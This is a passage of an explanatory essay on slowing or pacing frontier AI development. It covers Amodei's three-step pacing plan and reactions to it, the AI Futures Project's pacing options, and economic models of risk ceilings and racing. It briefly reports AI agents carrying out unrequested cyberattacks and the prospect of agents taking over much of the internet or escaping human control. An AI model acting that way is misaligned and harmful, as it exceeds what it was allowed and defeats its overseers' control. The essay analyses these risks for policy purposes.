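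Sandberg replies that prediction is sometimes fairly easy. The danger may follow from a technology's defining feature. This was true of nuclear weapons, since physicists knew how much more energy nuclear reactions release than chemical ones. People can also learn from earlier versions if a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. General-purpose technologies such as AI are the hardest to judge because they have so many uses.

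A protective project also needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each have a one-in-five chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one supports it is 89 per cent. Restraint is harder because it fails if any one laboratory goes ahead. If 20 laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is safe, the chance that at least one runs it is 64 per cent. Sandberg therefore expects it to be easier to speed up protection than to hold back danger. His argument depends on funders judging projects better than chance, though, because one mistaken funder is also enough to support a harmful project that looks protective.

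### Whether technology follows a fixed path

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a course that people can do little to change. *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, a 2025 essay by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, defends a version of this view. It compares civilisation to a stream running downhill rather than a ship with a captain. It argues that each discovery makes the next ones possible, and that competition pushes people to adopt whatever works. As evidence, it cites inventions that several people made independently at about the same time.

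Independent discovery is good evidence that one inventor's refusal seldom stops a technology, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a vaccine will arrive five years before or after a pathogen. Mechanize also thinks that people can choose whether to speed up automation. If people can speed up one technology without speeding up the others, they can change the order in which they arrive.

Some inventions could be built long before anyone builds them. Charles Babbage planned a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and the workshops of his day could probably have made its parts accurately enough, but nobody completed one of his designs until 1991. Sandberg calls such inventions "sleeping beauties". People who want to change the order in which technologies arrive should look for protective ones of this kind, because a little money and attention might advance them by decades.

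Unlike a sleeping beauty, AI has thousands of researchers and some of the world's richest companies working on it, so if one laboratory stopped, others would soon make the same discoveries. Mechanize's argument is therefore fairly strong against anyone who hopes to delay AI by persuading a single company, but weak against someone who wants to fund neglected defences.

### Commercial pressure

Customers are good at making companies reduce dangers that they notice and that affect them personally. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, never recovered from a series of crashes, and its competitors learned to build much safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this a "safety loop".

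Refrigerators show where the market's feedback loop for safety stops working. Manufacturers replaced ammonia, which could poison people in their kitchens, with chemicals called CFCs, which seemed harmless. CFCs turned out to destroy the ozone layer, and no customer could protect it by choosing a different refrigerator, so governments had to intervene. Nielsen expects markets to supply too little safety when a danger is slow, hard to measure or mainly affects people other than the buyer. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the AI product involved.

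Research grants for safety also compete with much larger spending by companies. DARPA's winners shared $8.5 million. The largest technology companies were expected to invest $745 billion in 2026, or about $8.5 million every six minutes. Not all of that investment is for AI, and companies also fund security and safety research themselves. But a funder who wants protective technologies to be developed first can't match what companies spend on making models more capable.

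Small grants can still matter if defences are cheap, as many of those Buterin proposes are. For expensive ones, governments would have to change what is profitable, for example by taxing risky products, holding companies liable for harm, or promising to buy a protective product once it exists. Solar power became competitive after decades of research and public support. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their goals forward by at least a decade, but each took a noticeable share of the US budget. A government is unlikely to spend that much on a defence against something that hasn't happened yet.

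### Building more of what already works

Arguments about progress often fail to distinguish building more of what already works, such as houses, railways and power lines, from advancing technologies that could transform society, such as AI and synthetic biology. Someone who makes this distinction can want both faster growth and more caution.

A new railway changes how people travel, but towns already have laws and habits for dealing with railways. A transformative technology can change many things at once. The car, for example, helped change courtship as well as transport, because it let young couples get away from watching neighbours. Laws, treaties and social customs all depend on people having some idea of how others will behave. If technology keeps changing what people can do and what they stand to gain, they may not have time to work out new rules before the next change.

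Many existing rules restrict ordinary projects more than dangerous ones. A town can spend years deciding whether to allow a block of flats, while a company can release a more capable AI model without any comparable public decision. Nielsen suggests that the slowdown in growth since about 1970 may partly reflect a society learning to manage danger, after companies had introduced leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs with very little oversight. If so, some growth was lost to measures that protected people. But rules that delay ordinary housing do nothing to prevent an engineered pandemic, and a government could relax them while tightening controls on dangerous research.

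Policies that speed up construction can also speed up AI development. A data centre is an ordinary building with a large electricity supply, but its owner may use it to train the most capable AI models. Cheaper power and faster permits would help that owner as much as they would help a hospital. A government that wanted both growth and caution about AI would have to regulate what happens inside some buildings as well as how quickly people can build them.

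Building more of what already exists can't sustain growth forever. If Gordon is right, the gains from an invention end once nearly everyone has it, so new ideas would eventually be necessary. But many countries are short of houses, transport and clean power, and could grow for decades by building them. In the meantime, they wouldn't have to take large risks with AI just to keep living standards rising.

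## Proposals to slow frontier AI

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed the letter, but many other technology leaders disagreed. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that frontier AI should advance more slowly.

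### Why company leaders changed their minds

Dario Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compared using them to learn how to control dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are capable enough to go wrong in the ways that worry him, so researchers can now study real failures. He argues that an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger.

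Two developments persuaded Amodei to ask for more time. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). That same year, AI agents at several companies carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incidents did little harm. They are good evidence that companies don't fully control their agents, but we can't infer from them how soon such agents could do serious damage.

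Employees also pressed for a slowdown. Over the summer, more than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, the Anthropic scientist Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

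### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. His first proposed step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as banks sometimes have government supervisors working in their offices. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

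Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to give them legal permission. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that others can verify their compliance. In the meantime, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and try to stop Chinese companies from stealing American models or training their own on the American models' outputs.

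Amodei does not want to halt training or technical progress. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that not building it would deprive humanity of great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain this last belief, and asks him to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone. If China stopped too, the worry about authoritarian states would largely disappear, and Amodei's case against a pause would depend on his other two reasons.

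### Support and objections

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit independent evaluators too. But according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he didn't think companies needed to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Amodei's essay pointed to the "right path forward". He had proposed in July that the industry set up a standards body to test frontier models before release.

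Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger that most concerns Amodei, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The public would also lose the benefits of the unreleased model and might gain little safety in return.

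David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. He had reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company near the front of a race may gain if everyone has to slow down. Self-interest is a good reason to have outsiders set and check the limits, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the evaluators but insisted that a handful of organisations must not end up controlling AI.

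The American and Chinese governments were unenthusiastic. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for pacing to end the West's lead. The White House later became somewhat more receptive. By the end of November it had published an Accord on Super Intelligence that encouraged the whole industry to take steps like Amodei's evaluators. It had also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this doesn't limit what either country trains.

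### What the companies have done since

OpenAI paused training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. In mid-September, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while staff added new safeguards. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, but Mowshowitz says neither company has shown them everything an employee could see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

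On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law: companies would assess their own risks, outsiders would test the models, evaluators would work inside each company, and the government would limit both recursive self-improvement and the overall pace. The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

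These measures differ greatly in how much time they gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate the delays, and describes all of the figures as very uncertain. If the 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait over the same period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research would continue in the meantime.

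*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. It kept releasing products, and it alone decides when the safety work is finished. Anthropic gave up more when it held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably lost much of a several-month lead. That delay is some evidence of sincerity, but competitors and the public can't rely on a limit that one company can lift whenever it likes.

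### Four options for a government

In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for what a government could require.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing to serve outside customers | They could prepare training data and resume quickly |
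| Compute floors | At least 70 per cent of computing for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research | Safety research can also make models more capable |
| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Each company may create less than a 1 per cent existential risk a month | Nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk |

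The publication requirement is meant to deter companies from using their safety computing to improve their models. A company that did so secretly would have to publish the results, and its competitors would benefit without paying. But the same rule might discourage a company from using its best code in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to its newest models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests a safety floor of about 5 per cent at first, and a higher one once the government has seen how it works.

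Compute floors would add most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and better AI can help with safety research. A nine-month lag would have more effect then, because faster progress puts a nine-month-old model further behind the newest one.

In August the group considered a risk ceiling the best option in principle. It would reward a company for choosing a safer design as well as for slowing down, and let companies advance faster when they could show that doing so was safe. But the assessors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened while companies pressed them for a low number. An official could also use the assessors' judgments to punish a company the government disliked. Breaches of a compute floor are easier to prove than breaches of a risk ceiling.

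Even 1 per cent a month is a very high risk. American aviation regulators allow an aircraft at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. If the rule slowed the same development so that it took 30 months, the total would be about 60 per cent. A monthly ceiling limits total risk only if companies stay well below it or development soon ends safely.

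Lifland now takes a stronger position. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume only if China is determined to race, in which case he would go as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, while Amodei seems to hope the United States could do it largely by itself.

### Promising safety and speed together

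A government that slows AI will probably want to promise that the danger will stay below some limit and that rivals won't have time to overtake. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when a government can keep both promises. Gan imagines a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer.

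Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects every later model:

hazard rate = (state risk + transition risk × speed) × e^(−S)

Gan counts state risk per month and transition risk per unit of progress. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard rate.

Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project. The dangerous period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The laboratory starts with 45 per cent of its computing power serving customers, 50 per cent in capability research and 5 per cent in safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

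The government promises a ceiling of about 4.9 per cent a month on the combined risk from three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month from state risk alone, which means a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. That rate is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times.

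If all the computing went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the whole task would take just over 17 months. The deadline leaves 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 more. If productivity were below 57 per cent of Gan's assumption, it would be impossible to keep both promises under any rule. At half the assumed productivity, for example, the task would take more than 34 months.

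That is only a minimum, because a laboratory that puts everything into safety never develops the next model. Gan's solution is for the laboratory to do only safety research for a year and then resume development. By then its computing has quadrupled, so the capability research that once needed half of it needs only an eighth. The laboratory can follow its original path exactly a year late and still put the other seven-eighths into safety. It keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work if the figure is between 57 and 69 per cent.

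At 69 per cent, the plan leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The next table compares versions of the plan, taking safety research to be exactly as productive as Gan assumes.

| Policy | Catastrophe risk, per cent | Services lost over two years, per cent | Services lost over five years, per cent |
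| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| A year of learning, then all spare computing for safety | 2 | 100 | 13 |
| A year of learning, then the usual 5 per cent for safety | 9 | 51 | 4.7 |
| Cheapest plan that keeps both promises | 8 | 52 | 4.1 |

The plan that puts 5 per cent of the computing into safety doesn't quite keep the hazard rate under the ceiling. The cheapest plan that does allows seven and a half months for learning, then puts about 40 per cent into safety.

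The strictest plan would be harder than the 13 per cent figure suggests. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, and the five-year loss is small only because AI services would be so much more valuable afterwards. A patient who needed help in the second year would not benefit from that later value. Gan also assumes that computing doubles every six months whatever the rule, growing 32-fold in 30 months, but it is hard to see who would pay for this growth while the laboratory had no customers.

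### How far to trust the scenario

All of these results rest on judgments rather than measurements. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. A lower starting risk doesn't change the productivity that the two promises require, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If a government kept the same ceiling, a lower starting risk would make that ceiling easier to meet.

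The estimate of how productive safety research is has even less support, since nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the danger. Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that risk assessments and a ceiling could cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. He treats that cut as the effect of a one-year pause, which implies that a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Any doubts about the guess therefore apply to this figure too.

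If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk of catastrophe, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer. In the scenario, compute floors would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, and a long lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points. A one-year pause at the start would still lower the risk by almost five points, because computing would keep growing during the pause and the laboratory would later pass through the dangerous levels more quickly. But if moving quickly is itself dangerous, that rapid catching up is the overhang Bostrom warns about.

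Gan also uses the scenario to test Amodei's argument that better models make safety research more useful, which might favour developing further before pausing. Gan finds that a one-year pause would do most good at the very beginning, when it would protect everything that followed, even if safety research became three times as productive over the period. Waiting helps noticeably only if half the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. The best time to start is then about nine months in, and the pause leaves a risk of 27 per cent instead of 30. Late pauses are much less useful, because three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

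Laboratories could take the extra computing for safety research from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that taking it from customers, mostly early on, could cut the risk from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any model. Customers would lose about a ninth of their services during the 18 months. They would lose less if the computing came from capability research, provided the laboratory already uses most of its computing for research. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its computing spending went on things other than serving paying customers, which is high enough to meet this condition.

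### Learning about harms before they spread

Going slowly may be worthwhile even if nobody does safety research, because people may need time to discover a technology's harms. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) studies this situation and concludes that society should adopt such a technology gradually.

Suppose a new technology has an 80 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 20 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 300. Adopting it everywhere now is worth 80 − 60 = 20 on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is harmful, but would reduce the gain by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. But if people can learn about the technology only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. Joshua Gans, another economist, found in 2025 that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption.

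Learning from use and learning from the passage of time probably both matter for AI. Engineers find some faults only when many people use a model, while effects on children or jobs may take years to appear, however many people use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in a model where a company knows more than the regulator. The company either gains more than the public if things go well or suffers less if they go badly, so it wants to go too fast.

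One model implies that a regulator should cap how far a company can expand its technology in each period, and change the cap as evidence arrives. The company pays nothing for expansion below the cap and may not exceed it. If it expands more slowly than the cap allows, it is probably waiting for possible bad news, and this caution also helps the public. Under such a cap, the public does at least as well as if the regulator controlled the technology directly with only its own information. No other kind of rule in the model both guarantees this and remains one the regulator will want to keep as events unfold.

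This favours a waiting period that officials can adjust over a fixed 60-day rule, and a speed limit over a tax on AI development. But the model includes only one company, and a speed limit does much less good if another company can go ahead without one.

### Why companies race anyway

A company may race to build a technology that it would prefer nobody to build. Suppose the first company to build advanced AI gains 10, but the risk of disaster creates an expected loss of 20 for every company, whoever builds it. On average, the winner loses 10 and the others lose 20. They would all be better off if everyone stopped, but if someone is going to build it, each would rather be first.

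In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Beyond a certain number of companies in the model, all of them race even though the expected value of winning is negative.

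Mergers could make AI safer in some circumstances, which conflicts with Nadella's wish to avoid concentrating control. The model also allows for rules on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor. Each has problems, but unlike appeals to company leaders' consciences, they all change what companies gain from racing.

Companies can sometimes restrain themselves without government intervention. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies whose technology may get ahead of what is safe, risking a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If the companies are evenly matched and only slightly past the safe level, both may pause, because safety research will soon catch up. If they are far past it, they race, because the wait would be long and, in the model, each further step adds no more danger than the one before. Gan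 notes that agreements are harder to sustain when companies can hide how capable their models are. This strengthens the case for Amodei's evaluators, and for admitting them before the companies are far past the safe level.

### Whether pacing answers the fear of lost progress

The delays that companies have accepted so far are far shorter than those that worry people who fear stagnation. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cause a delay of weeks, and Amodei's proposed law a delay of a few months. The AI Futures Project estimates that, without an agreement with China, the United States could slow down for about a year before China caught up. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, which would require an international agreement.

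If AI would otherwise have prevented every death, a five-month delay would lead to about 26 million deaths. By the comparison used earlier for a year's delay, it would still save more people alive today than it killed if it lowered the risk of extinction by about a third of a percentage point. That reduction is small if the risk is near 75 per cent, but large if the risk is below 1 per cent.

Pacing also need not take existing AI away from anyone. A rule that reserved 70 per cent of computing for customers would give them more than the 45 per cent they have in Gan's scenario. Doctors and scientists could do more with current models while they waited for better ones. The extra computing would help only with problems that current models can solve, but this is still an advantage over Musk's suggestion of withholding new capabilities while research continues.

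How a slowdown ends depends on its form. Anthropic can end its own delay at any time, and Congress could repeal a waiting period. A strict risk ceiling is more likely to last. In Gan's scenario, keeping to the ceiling would cause a delay of 25 months if safety research were half as productive as he assumes, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. If safety research achieved nothing, the final model would never meet the ceiling, and a temporary limit would become a permanent ban without anyone having voted for one. A deadline would prevent that, but only by letting the risk exceed the ceiling. A government should therefore decide in advance whether it will give up the ceiling or the deadline if it can't keep both.

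An American slowdown would hold China back somewhat even if China didn't join, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is now four to eight months behind, and thinks the United States could speed up again if it were about to lose the lead. The safety knowledge gained by then would still be useful. But if the United States abandoned the slowdown near the end, it would rush through the stage with most of the danger in Gan's scenario.
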